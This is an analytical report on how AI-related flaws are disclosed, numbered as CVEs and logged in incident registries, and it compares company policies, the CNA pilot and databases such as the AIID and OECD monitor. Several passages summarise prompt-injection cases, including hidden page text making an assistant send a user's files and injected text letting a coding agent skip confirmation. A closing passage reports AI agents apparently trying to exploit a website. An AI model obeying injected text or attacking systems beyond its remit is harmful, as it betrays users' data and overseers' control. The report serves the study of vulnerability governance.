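Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how much of this reaches the CVE list. The study covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them. It used an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", meaning an attack on the AI itself. It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of attack types.

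About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial AI made up 0.52%, or about 670. Maugeri saw more adversarial records from 2024 on, but some of NIST's attack types remained underrepresented.

Fluency Security (2025) counted four AI-related CVEs in 2024 and thirteen in 2025 up to the time of writing. It counted a much narrower class, mostly prompt injection, so its figures and the larger count could both be right under their own definitions. The gap is large enough that quoting any total without its definition could mislead readers.

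The adversarial figure is also sensitive to small sorting errors. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 records, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The general finding, that AI-related records are a small minority and mostly concern conventional software, is more robust than the exact percentages. The finding fits NVIDIA's view of where vulnerabilities occur, but it would look the same if CNAs declined to number model behaviour, so it cannot show which view is right.

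### Proving a flaw that appears only sometimes

An ordinary exploit usually works whenever the conditions are right, so a vendor can confirm it by repeating the steps. A model, however, may give different answers to the same prompt. This hardly matters if the policy forbids a behaviour outright, since one leaked ticket is enough to show that an agent can leak tickets. It matters more when a developer documents a rate, for instance that the model gives a forbidden answer to fewer than 1% of requests of a certain kind, because a single forbidden answer doesn't show that the rate is wrong.

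Suppose a researcher makes 100 such requests and gets four forbidden answers. The observed rate is 4%, but another 100 requests might well produce two or seven. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For n attempts and an observed rate r, it contains every true rate p that satisfies

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With r = 0.04 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. The whole interval is above 1%, so the test contradicts a claim that the rate is under 1%. It neither confirms nor refutes a claim of under 5%, because the interval includes rates above and below 5%. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the researcher would need more than 1,800 attempts to bring the whole interval below 5%.

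A test result contradicts a developer's claim only if the test measured what the claim described. A claim about ordinary users' requests hardly applies to a prompt that an attacker has spent a week refining. Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many prompts and reporting only the one that produced the most failures. If a model's true failure rate is 1% on every prompt, the chance of four or more failures in 100 attempts at one prompt is under 2%. But a researcher who tests 50 different prompts, 100 times each, has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one such result. A good report would therefore list every prompt tried or include a fresh test of the successful one.

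A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At 4% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 1% the chance is 63%. Whether a documented rate of under 1% is safe depends on whether the application limits attempts, which is another reason to look at the whole product as well as the model.

Silent updates make all of this harder. AI services often change at least daily, as the working group noted in 2024. Suppose the vendor repeats the researcher's test a week later and gets no forbidden answers in 100 attempts. The vendor may have fixed the problem, changed the model for some other reason, or just been lucky. Zero forbidden answers in 100 attempts is consistent with any true rate up to about 3.7%, which overlaps with the researcher's interval, so the two results do not prove that the model has changed. The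 vendor can check its update logs, but the researcher usually cannot.

The CVE rules partly address this by allowing a record to identify an affected product by dates as well as by version numbers. The researcher can save the prompts, outputs and times, and the record can give the week in which the service behaved this way. But only the vendor can say when the behaviour began or ended, and a vendor may not want a record at all. OpenAI, for example, generally does not reserve CVE IDs for server-side issues. The problem is much smaller for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact file and test it again.

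### Judging a model against its own documentation

An early attempt to decide such cases in public took place in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. There, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open, downloadable language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. Participants had to show that the institute needed to tell the public more about what the model was for, what it could do or what hazards it posed. They did not have to find a security breach. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, decided on changes to the documentation and paid cash bounties for successful ones.

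This gave the panel a written standard to compare the behaviour with, which providers of language models often fail to supply. The panel could accept a report of bias or bad advice without deciding whether to call it a vulnerability. The paper draws lessons about how to run a reporting process, what documents it needs and how to staff it. The staffing lesson applies to any body that handles the wider category of flaws, because several hundred people can produce claims about a model much faster than a small panel can check them statistically.

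The method also gives developers a reason to document little, because reporters then have less to contradict. A developer can answer a valid report by adding a warning instead of changing the model. That was the intended result in the OLMo exercise, which aimed to improve documentation. The developer's own staff judged the reports in that exercise (proposals for independent panels came later). For a commercial vendor, adding warnings could become an easy way to close cases. Counting violations of implicit policies, as *FLARE-AI* does, would partly prevent this.

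The exercise took place before the attacks on ServiceNow's and GitHub's agents. Those attacks would have been easier to judge in one respect, because a panel could have used the customer's access rules as its standard.

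## What do AI companies accept, refuse and decide for themselves?

People who find something wrong with ChatGPT or Claude normally report it to the company that makes the product, whose staff decide what to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a CNA for its own products by November 2025, when it published its rules for assigning CVE IDs. It generally numbers flaws in software that people install, but not those on its servers. A flaw also has to be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations don't qualify, and neither do fixes that only add a second layer of protection. The rules don't cover jailbreaks or hallucinations, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate safety channels.

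NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, that gave pages on any openai.com address access to privileged browser functions. OpenAI's forum, which had such an address, had a weakness that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. By combining the two, the attacker could read the visitor's browsing history and open or close tabs. OpenAI rated the browser flaw 6.0 out of 10, or "medium", and the NVD had not added its own score. The CVE record covers the browser, which users had to update. The forum's weakness was on OpenAI's side, so under the policy it would generally not get a number.

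It is reasonable for OpenAI not to assign CVE numbers to server flaws when it can fix them for everyone and customers have nothing to install. But a company whose confidential conversations leaked would still want to know, and the CVE rules recommend assigning a number when outsiders need to assess their own risk. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though Copilot is an online service. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw in ChatGPT would generally have no CVE record.

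OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and how severe it is. OpenAI asks the researcher to keep the details private until it has a fix or an adequate workaround. The two sides then agree on when to publish. Researchers can ask for public credit, and OpenAI decides whether to pay those who report through its bug bounty. The bounty offered up to $20,000 when it began, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*.

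The policy offers no internal appeal. A researcher who is refused a CVE ID can use the CVE Program's dispute procedure, but this would rarely help with jailbreaks, because the CVE rules weigh against assigning IDs to most of them.

Anthropic takes security reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for many companies. Its disclosure programme covers the websites, apps and other internet-facing systems it owns or controls. Anthropic also pays bounties but excludes some types of finding, subject to its own discretion. ITPro reports that Microsoft has widened its bounty to cover all its products and third-party code. Google does not pay for new reports of known issues in Antigravity, its coding tool.

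The result of a report therefore depends a good deal on which company receives it and how that company's rules classify the problem.

| Company | What somebody reports | How the company treats it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An important, exploitable flaw in software that people install | Vulnerability | Generally a CVE ID, possibly a bounty |
| OpenAI | A similar flaw on its servers | Vulnerability | Generally no CVE ID, possibly a bounty |
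| OpenAI | A jailbreak | Safety issue | No CVE ID; the report belongs in a separate channel |
| Anthropic | Harm from files that its coding agent changed in an auto-accept mode | The user's responsibility | Not a vulnerability |
| Anthropic | A problem that a broader fix already under way will cover | Probably a duplicate | Probably a closed report |
| Google | Data theft from Antigravity by prompt injection | Known issue | No bounty |
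| Microsoft | A data leak from Copilot (EchoLeak) | Vulnerability | A CVE ID |

### Refusing without a ruling

A company that rules a report out of scope does not have to decide whether the researcher is right. OpenAI's safety staff may still train the next model to resist a reported jailbreak. But without a CVE record, no one has an entry to look up or dispute, and a business that built a product on the model may never hear about the problem.

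The way a researcher describes a finding can determine which staff see it. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant send a stranger one of the user's files. The researcher could call this "a bypass of the model's policy", which sounds like a safety issue, or "a leak of private files", which sounds like a vulnerability. Under OpenAI's definition, it should go to the security team either way because it compromises confidential data. But a hurried employee who sorts reports by title could send the first version to the safety team, which might then try to train the model to ignore such text. A more dependable fix would be to stop the assistant from sending files without permission.

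Still, there are good reasons for two channels. Engineers who repair software have no special expertise in what a chatbot should say about poisons, and jailbreaks are common enough to overwhelm them. Separate channels would do less harm if the safety channel also issued public decisions that researchers could contest.

Anthropic asks researchers who find a weakness in several companies' products to report it to each company separately, so that all of them can assess it. A jailbreak that works on four companies' models could therefore lead to four different verdicts, none of them public and with no shared name to connect them. Security tools also lacked shared names for flaws before 1999, but people could read the competing databases.

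### Where does Claude Code's responsibility end?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it asks for permission before risky steps. The NVD lists a flaw that let it skip a confirmation because its list of safe commands was too broad. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to insert text into what Claude Code was reading, a form of prompt injection. GitHub, acting as the CNA, rated the flaw 7.1, or "high", and Anthropic fixed it with an automatic update.

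Anthropic takes a different view when the user has turned off confirmation. In its auto-accept mode, Claude Code can change every file in the folder where it is working, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. The CVE Program's August 2026 rules support this if Anthropic documents the mode well. But people turn on this mode because approving every edit is tedious, and some may not realise that permission to change a file can in effect be permission to run a program, so the strength of Anthropic's position depends on how well it warns them.

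In a 2026 dispute, Francesco Cipollone of the firm Phoenix Security confirmed three flaws in Claude Code's default configuration, so Anthropic could not point to a setting the user had changed. All three are of a common type in which a program passes text to the operating system without making sure that the system won't treat it as a command. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a hostile blog post, reports that Anthropic's disclosure programme closed two of the three as "Info". All three nevertheless have CVE IDs.

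An informational rating usually means that a company accepts the facts but sees no risk that calls for action. Anthropic's rating would be reasonable if the attacker first needed control of the user's computer, because such an attacker could run commands anyway. It would be hard to defend if a stranger could supply the text, for instance in a project that the user downloads. The CVE IDs do not settle whether the rating was right, but they give users something to look up, which they would not have if Anthropic's rating had been final. Anthropic has since become a CNA, so a researcher with a similar report must now normally ask Anthropic for a CVE ID.

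Google's position on Antigravity is easier to defend than denying the flaw would be. By listing data theft as a known issue and working on fixes, Google accepts that the flaw exists and that the company has to act. Refusing to pay for the same weakness twice is also normal practice, but it gives outsiders less reason to look for new ways to exploit that weakness, and a partial fix could leave some of those ways open.

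### What may Anthropic and OpenAI number?

Press accounts conflict on which flaws Anthropic and OpenAI may number. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This is an ordinary vendor's scope, which would cover flaws in Claude Code but not flaws that Claude finds in someone else's web server. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that the CVE Program had given Anthropic and OpenAI "temporary CNA status" to number flaws their models discover in certain software.

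The two accounts probably describe different powers. OpenAI was a CNA for its own products months before the pilot, so only an additional research role can be new and temporary for it. Infosecurity Magazine added to the confusion in April by describing CNA status as something both companies might gain in the future. Most likely, each company has a lasting right to judge flaws in its own products and a temporary right to number some of the flaws its models find elsewhere.

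The evidence is weaker for the research role than for the vendor role. Cybersecurity Dive does not quote either company's research scope, and the CVE Board's minutes for 19 August describe the pilot as operating "within existing CNA rules and scopes". The pilot's terms also include an ambiguous phrase about focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications". Read alone, this could mean the labs' own products, but most of the terms only make sense for software made by others.

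AISLE, a company that finds flaws in widely used open-source projects, became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products under ENISA on 22 July 2026. On 26 August, its scope under ENISA expanded to include flaws it finds in other people's software, provided no other CNA covers that software, according to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA* (2026).

None of this gives outsiders a say in how AI models themselves should behave. If Claude finds a memory error in a web server, the maintainers can inspect the code and test the error without knowing anything about Claude. But if someone gets Claude to reveal private data, the dispute is about Claude, and Anthropic writes the policy that defines how Claude should behave. The companies treat these two kinds of flaw separately. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*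 generally excludes reports that researchers send to Anthropic, which fall under another policy. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers only third-party software.

It is easy to confuse the flaws an AI company finds with the flaws in its own products when counting CVE records. VulnCheck searched the CVE list for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Forty credited Anthropic or affiliated researchers with finding a flaw, while the other 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' integrations with them. Counting all 75 as Anthropic's discoveries would have nearly doubled the true figure.

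### The terms of the pilot

The CVE Program designed the Frontier AI Researcher CNA pilot for companies whose models may find flaws faster than its usual process can handle. Part of the difficulty is that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects, where it can be unclear who should assign the number, as Daniel Larson of CISA described at the program's July 2026 forum. The pilot runs for six months at first, after which the program will review the results, risks and workload and decide whether to continue, change or end it.

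Participants must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. The terms do not require that person to be independent, so an employee of the AI company could presumably do it. The company should also suggest a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one.

Who assigns the number depends on who makes the affected product:

- If the vendor is a CNA, or the CVE Program's partner list names it under another CNA, the AI company must not assign an ID.
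- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the AI company must work with that one unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- If the vendor is not a CNA, it can choose one. After 72 hours the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record itself, if no other CNA has done so.

A vendor that is a CNA therefore still decides first whether to number a flaw in its products, and an AI company that disagrees has to dispute the decision like any other researcher. This also protects AI companies from one another. OpenAI would decide whether to number a flaw that Claude found in Atlas, and Anthropic would decide whether to number one that an OpenAI model found in Claude Code.

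The 72-hour rule gives AI companies the most power over small projects. Suppose Anthropic tells a volunteer maintainer about a flaw at 18:00 on a Friday. If the period starts with that message, Anthropic could assign the number and publish the record at 18:00 on Monday, perhaps before the volunteer has read the message. This is unlikely, because other terms require the company to try to avoid exposing users to flaws that have no fix. The 72 hours are better understood as the time a maintainer has to choose a CNA than as a deadline for repairs, but this isn't in the terms, and a maintainer might not know it.

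Under the pilot's rules, participants also should not number a flaw that could matter only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup. The curl project refused a number to its leading-dot bug for a similar reason. The rule gives maintainers some protection against a model that is good at finding far-fetched attacks. But a flaw that qualifies and becomes public should get a CVE record, however minor it is. This applies to minor flaws that OpenAI publishes in volunteers' projects, even though OpenAI numbers flaws in its own products only if they are important.

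Members of the CVE Board said on 5 August that the pilot adds expectations for participants and does not change the rules for existing CNAs. Two weeks later, the Board asked for a small group to review questions of scope, duplicate findings and credit. These questions will matter if two companies' models find the same bug within days of each other. On 2 September, the Board called for a formal process for dealing with CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and retraining and ending with possible removal from the program.

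### More findings than people can check

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software over the previous year. Security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

That rate is based on whether a reviewer thinks a bug is real, which is a lower standard than whether the maintainers consider it a vulnerability. It includes bugs somebody else had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard for an attacker to reach. Curl's leading-dot bug could have counted as a success by this measure. Anthropic warns that the rate is only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

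Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, sending 3,225 of them (63%) straight to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers ask for such reports. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

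So far Anthropic's findings have led to only 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some findings receiving both. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI finds. The plan draws on experience with the programming language PHP and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

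This formal authority may matter less when maintainers have no time to use it. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that reports from newer models are mostly valid, but that the mistaken ones have become more convincing. Checking one can take so long that a maintainer may decide it looks "valid enough" and fix it, Cybersecurity Dive reports. This may be a sensible use of time if the fix is harmless, but it means the maintainer has accepted the report without verifying it. If a CVE record follows, security teams elsewhere will assume that someone verified the flaw.

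### One company in three roles

The conflict of interest is greatest when a company's model finds a flaw in the company's own product. If Claude found one in Claude Code, Anthropic would be the maker, the finder and the CNA. It could fix the flaw in an automatic update without anyone outside the company knowing the flaw had existed. OpenAI's policy covers only flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so it does not commit the company to numbering flaws that its own staff or models find through those processes.

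As models do more of the searching, companies may find and fix a larger share of their flaws privately. Users would benefit from the faster repairs, but outsiders use the public record to judge how safe a product is. Companies' records would then look better partly because fewer outsiders had found the flaws first.

AI companies have the opposite incentive when they report flaws in other people's software, because a long list of serious discoveries advertises the model that made them. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic acknowledged Claude had overestimated the severity of flaws compared with outside reviewers. This is evidence that a model should not make the final decision on severity, but not that Anthropic inflated the ratings, since it disclosed the discrepancy itself. Anthropic's public ledger can show up to three ratings for a flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainers. VulnCheck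 complains that the ledger leaves out the CVSS answers behind each score, so readers can't see why the raters disagree.

The ledger also prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding after committing to it. When Anthropic adds a finding, it can keep the details secret and publish a hash, a string of characters that a mathematical function computes from those details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can run the same function on them, and if even one character has changed, the hash will almost certainly be different. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list.

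The hashes cannot reveal a finding that Anthropic never entered in the ledger, which covers open-source software, not reports about Claude. The same method could work for those reports. If a company published a hash of each report on the day it arrived, including the ones it later refused, researchers could prove what they had reported and when, without revealing the flaw to attackers. The company's verdict would be no more independent, but outsiders could at least count the refusals.

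## Who records AI failures, and by whose standard?

Several public registries record AI failures whether or not the company involved agrees that anything went wrong. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025, so each registry's operators have written their own. The resulting registries differ greatly in size. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor for policymakers, *AIM*, which showed about 19,565 entries in early December. Two editors are responsible for what goes into the AIID, while the OECD uses language models to sort the news.

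### Two editors and five questions

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He explained in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating one another's mistakes, whereas aviation had become safe by studying its failures. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. Anyone can submit a report, but the database lists only McGregor and Daniel Atherton as incident editors. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, followed by anonymous contributors with a combined 156.

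*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To admit one, editors need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system doesn't have to be the main cause.

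Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a safeguard worked as designed. A security flaw that nobody has exploited is normally an "issue", which the database keeps separate from incidents. The attack AppOmni tested on ServiceNow's agents would probably be an issue, since only the researcher who found it used it.

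The AIID also counts differently from the CVE Program. A CNA mainly asks whether two problems could be fixed separately, while an AIID editor asks whether two reports describe the same event. A single flaw in a self-driving car that injures people in ten cities could therefore produce one CVE record and ten incidents. To keep repeats manageable, editors can mark a new case as a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system and similar causes and harms.

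The editors prefer evidence from a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent reporting with clear sources. They can accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They don't investigate the event themselves. The guide's governing principle is that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Most titles therefore include a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". A title can state a violation as fact when a court or regulator has formally found one, but after a settlement without an admission, the wrongdoing is still described as "alleged".

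The guide does not include an appeal procedure for companies named in an entry. Under the guide, editors should revise an entry if later reporting undermines one of its premises, and may have to remove it if nobody can support the claim that AI was involved. A company can send evidence, but the editors decide whether to change the entry. There is no equivalent of the CVE Program's disputed tag, so a denial would most likely appear as one more report attached to the incident.

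The rules have also changed. The AI Incident Database calls its criteria "adaptive" because people have long disagreed about what counts as AI. This is sensible for a young field, but it makes old and new entries harder to compare. Version 2 of the guide dates from October 2026, and most entries are older. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) already counted over 750 incidents.

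The database's funding is a more practical worry. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported rising hosting costs and sought sponsors among companies that sell AI risk management and compliance services. It offered sponsors benefits including "direct input into the development of the database". Such companies do better when customers worry about AI incidents, though there is no evidence that any sponsor has influenced an entry.

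### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD's monitor has the support of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
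- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The events come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

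The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that starts out as an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries to check whether it is already listed.

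The methodology page gives two different averages for new entries, about 10 and about 30 a day. The totals suggest that the second is closer. The OECD monitor had about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and grew by about 25 a day over the next eleven weeks. The AIID added 148 incidents from May to July, or fewer than two a day.

Much of this difference comes from the hazard category. On 2 December the monitor applied the hazard label to Elon Musk's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. A day earlier it had given the same label to cyberattacks on two Greek ministries, in which attackers used AI but defenders stopped them before they did any damage. The AIID would normally exclude Musk's prediction, but it might accept the attacks as near harm if the evidence showed that they had come close to succeeding.

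Another entry concerned a claim that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers. The OECD's model classified the event as an incident because the description clearly linked the AI to job losses, even though the model's output described the information as "unverified and anonymous". In effect, the model checked whether the story would be an incident if true. The AIID also accepts unproven claims, and its additions for that summer include disputes over AI replacing workers. But its editors are supposed to weigh the quality of a source and word the entry accordingly.

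The OECD and the AIID also treat data leaks differently. ClarityCheck, a service that uses AI to search for people by their faces, left more than nine million facial images in an open database because of a misconfiguration. The OECD listed the exposure, but the AIID's guide excludes such leaks unless an AI component caused them, even if the company's whole business is AI.

### How each method goes wrong

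The OECD's method is fast and covers far more news than two people could read. Each entry includes a short explanation of its label, so readers can spot a bad decision. But the models work only from what reporters wrote. The monitor writes an event's summary when it adds the entry, and it attaches new articles to the event for only four days. If a newspaper retracts a story a week later, the original summary will probably stay the same, and the correction could appear as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the articles and warns that the monitor may contain errors. Its methodology page describes no procedure for a company that objects.

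Human editors can wait for better evidence and change an entry years later, but what they record depends on what they have time to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes searching Kosovo's local media after news of faked videos around the country's election, then working backwards through earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without that search, these incidents might have stayed unknown outside Kosovo, and similar incidents may be going unrecorded in countries nobody has searched.

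The OECD's monitor is more useful for a quick view of what the world's press is reporting, but the AIID is a better starting point for deciding whether a particular event happened as described, mainly because its editors keep the sources together and mark what is only alleged.

### Controversies, weaknesses and attacks

Three other registries collect different things. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Independent researchers developed it, and the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as an independent public-interest resource. Its scope is very wide because it includes controversies, so a dispute over a system can qualify without the chain of cause and harm that the AIID looks for.

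The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It sorts submitted cases into security, ethics and performance, so it can list a biased lending model even though the model could not get a CVE ID. MITRE runs ATLAS, which focuses on attacks against AI systems and how to defend against them. The ATLAS incident form has 53 fields, while AIAAIC's has ten. Longpre and colleagues found no route to public disclosure in the ATLAS form, though MITRE does share reports with other organisations. AVID and AIAAIC, by contrast, publish the reports they receive but have no process for passing them on to the affected companies.

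These standards diverge widely on Anthropic's use of about 500,000 pirated books to train Claude, which led to a lawsuit the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The OECD's monitor lists this as an incident. The other classifications in the table are inferred from each registry's stated scope.

| Registry | Who runs it | What people can report | Required fields / all fields | Anthropic's use of pirated books |
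|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | OECD | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, through a form still in development | 7 / 29 | Incident |
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 / 19 | Probably out of scope |
| AIAAIC | Independent researchers | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 9 / 10 | Fits, at least as a controversy |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 / 13–19 | Poor fit, since the model has no weakness |
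| ATLAS | MITRE | Incidents | 15 / 53 | Poor fit, since nobody attacked an AI system |

The OECD and the AIID disagree here because the OECD's definition includes harm from the *development* of an AI system, and copying books to train a model is part of development. The AIID requires the AI itself to help cause the harm, and people copied the books before the model existed. The AIID's guide allows exceptions, so an editor could still admit the case.

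The OECD and AIID also handle the evidence differently. The OECD's model treated the settlement as confirmation of the harm, while AIID editors would keep calling the wrongdoing alleged unless Anthropic admitted it or a court ruled on it. The OECD's entry is dated 2 December 2026, even though Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025. The entry mentions Kristian Novak, a Croatian author whose work was among the books, so a late article about Novak may have been enough to create it. Anyone who counts entries could therefore count the same settlement more than once.

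### Twelve ways to report a flaw

A person who finds a flaw has to deal with more than these registries. Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, their tool for reporting flaws, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Before building it, they compared 12 reporting systems, including the five registries above, forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and forms from organisations that coordinate software security. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest group was the 14 academics, and nine experts came from AI developers.

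Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting systems existed, or which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight shared or coordinated them with other organisations. OpenAI's form for security flaws was the shortest, with 7 fields, while the ATLAS form had 53. A short form encourages people to report, but the recipient may then lack the details needed to reproduce the problem. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the person had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

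The categories don't match either. AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own list of harms, and the AIID referred to a third list. Other forms classify the type of flaw or the attacker's tactics instead. A category such as "psychological harm" in one system may have no equivalent in another, which makes it hard to combine their data or find duplicates. Google recognises four kinds of attack on a model's prompts but accepts only three in its reward programme.

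Some evidence is also illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as proof may be committing a crime. Of the 12 forms, only the AIID's gave guidance on this.

### One report, many recipients

FLARE-AI replaces repeated form-filling with a single report. The person reporting first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal process and shows the person which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which further questions appear and which of four types the report belongs to, covering incidents and potential harms, with or without a malicious actor. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.

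The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the models and problems in the report, and the person reporting chooses among them. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, one submission can reach all four, along with an incident database and a security agency. Researchers would no longer need to send the separate reports that Anthropic, for example, asks for. The tool would also help reports reach other companies whose models may have the same flaw, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

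FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and lets the recipients decide which are real. Its designers wanted to connect the existing systems without replacing them, and they acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. By default, the tool stores no reports on a server, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Without stored reports, it can't easily be used to settle whether a flaw is real, and it has no public record of what the recipients decided.

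Someone who looks up an AI flaw could still find four different answers based on the same facts, as a sample report in the paper shows. The report describes someone using ordinary access to OpenAI's service to extract the final layer of weights from two of its models, ada and babbage. It marks the flaw as having caused real-world harm and rates its severity "high". OpenAI could accept that the attack worked and still not assign a CVE ID, since it generally doesn't for flaws on its servers. An AIID editor would probably call it an issue, because it reads like a demonstration with no harmful use. Under the OECD's definition, it might be an incident if the extraction infringed OpenAI's intellectual property. It would fit well in ATLAS as an attack on an AI system.

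The yes-or-no questions don't prevent this, because the person who files the report answers them. The recipients might still disagree about whether copying part of a model already counts as harm. Sending reports to more places could also produce more conflicting verdicts, though this seems better than three of the four companies never hearing about a flaw.

Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had previously found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. They also warned that slight variations on the same prompt could flood recipients with near-duplicate reports. Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that receive such reports, including the AIID's parent organisation and Google. This probably made the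 tool easier for recipients to use, but it is also a reason to want an independent evaluation.

### How much weight does an entry carry?

An entry in one of these registries doesn't oblige anyone to act. Federal agencies get a deadline to address any flaw that CISA adds to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but a company can ignore an incident added to the AIID. Some laws do require companies to report serious incidents, but to the authorities rather than to these registries. The registries have influence mostly through the people who use their data. McGregor lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations and consultants among the AIID's users, so a mistaken entry could affect decisions far from the original event.

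An entry's reliability depends mostly on its sources. Incident 1825 records that a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026. Its source is a notice in which the city gave the time, reported that nobody was hurt and listed the cause as unknown. The notice is good evidence that the crash happened, but it does not show that the driving software was at fault. The source for Incident 1828 is the research organisation Epoch AI, which reported that AI agents operated by a safety-testing company had tried to exploit its website. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, and the AIID's rules do not allow editors to guess.

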